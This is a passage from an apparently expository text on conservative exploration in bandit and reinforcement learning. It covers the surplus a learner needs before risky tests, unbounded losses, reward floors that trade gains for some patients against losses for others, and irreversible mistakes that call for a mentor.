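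But inspection takes time. In the website example, a learner that gets its results 100 rounds late needs a surplus of 40 to be able to cover 100 zeros in a row, and building that surplus takes 400 rounds on the current site.

The size of the worst possible loss matters even more. If a single test of a new site could lose 1,000, the company would need to run its current site for about 10,000 rounds before the first test. If the possible loss has no limit, the company can never build up enough surplus to start testing.

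A floor on the total also lets gains for some people offset losses for others. If the standard treatment cures half of all patients and $\alpha = 0.2$, the floor allows up to 100 fewer recoveries among 1,000 patients than under the standard treatment. Cures among earlier patients keep the total above the floor but don't help the patients who would have recovered on the standard treatment.

Finally, offsetting losses with earlier gains makes sense only if the system can recover from the losses. A company that has gone bankrupt, for example, can't return to its old website. The bandit problem excludes this case because each round starts afresh, and Garcelon and colleagues exclude it by assuming that every state is reachable from every other. If some mistakes are permanent, the system can't safely discover them by trial and error, so it needs another source of knowledge, such as a mentor it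 can ask before acting.
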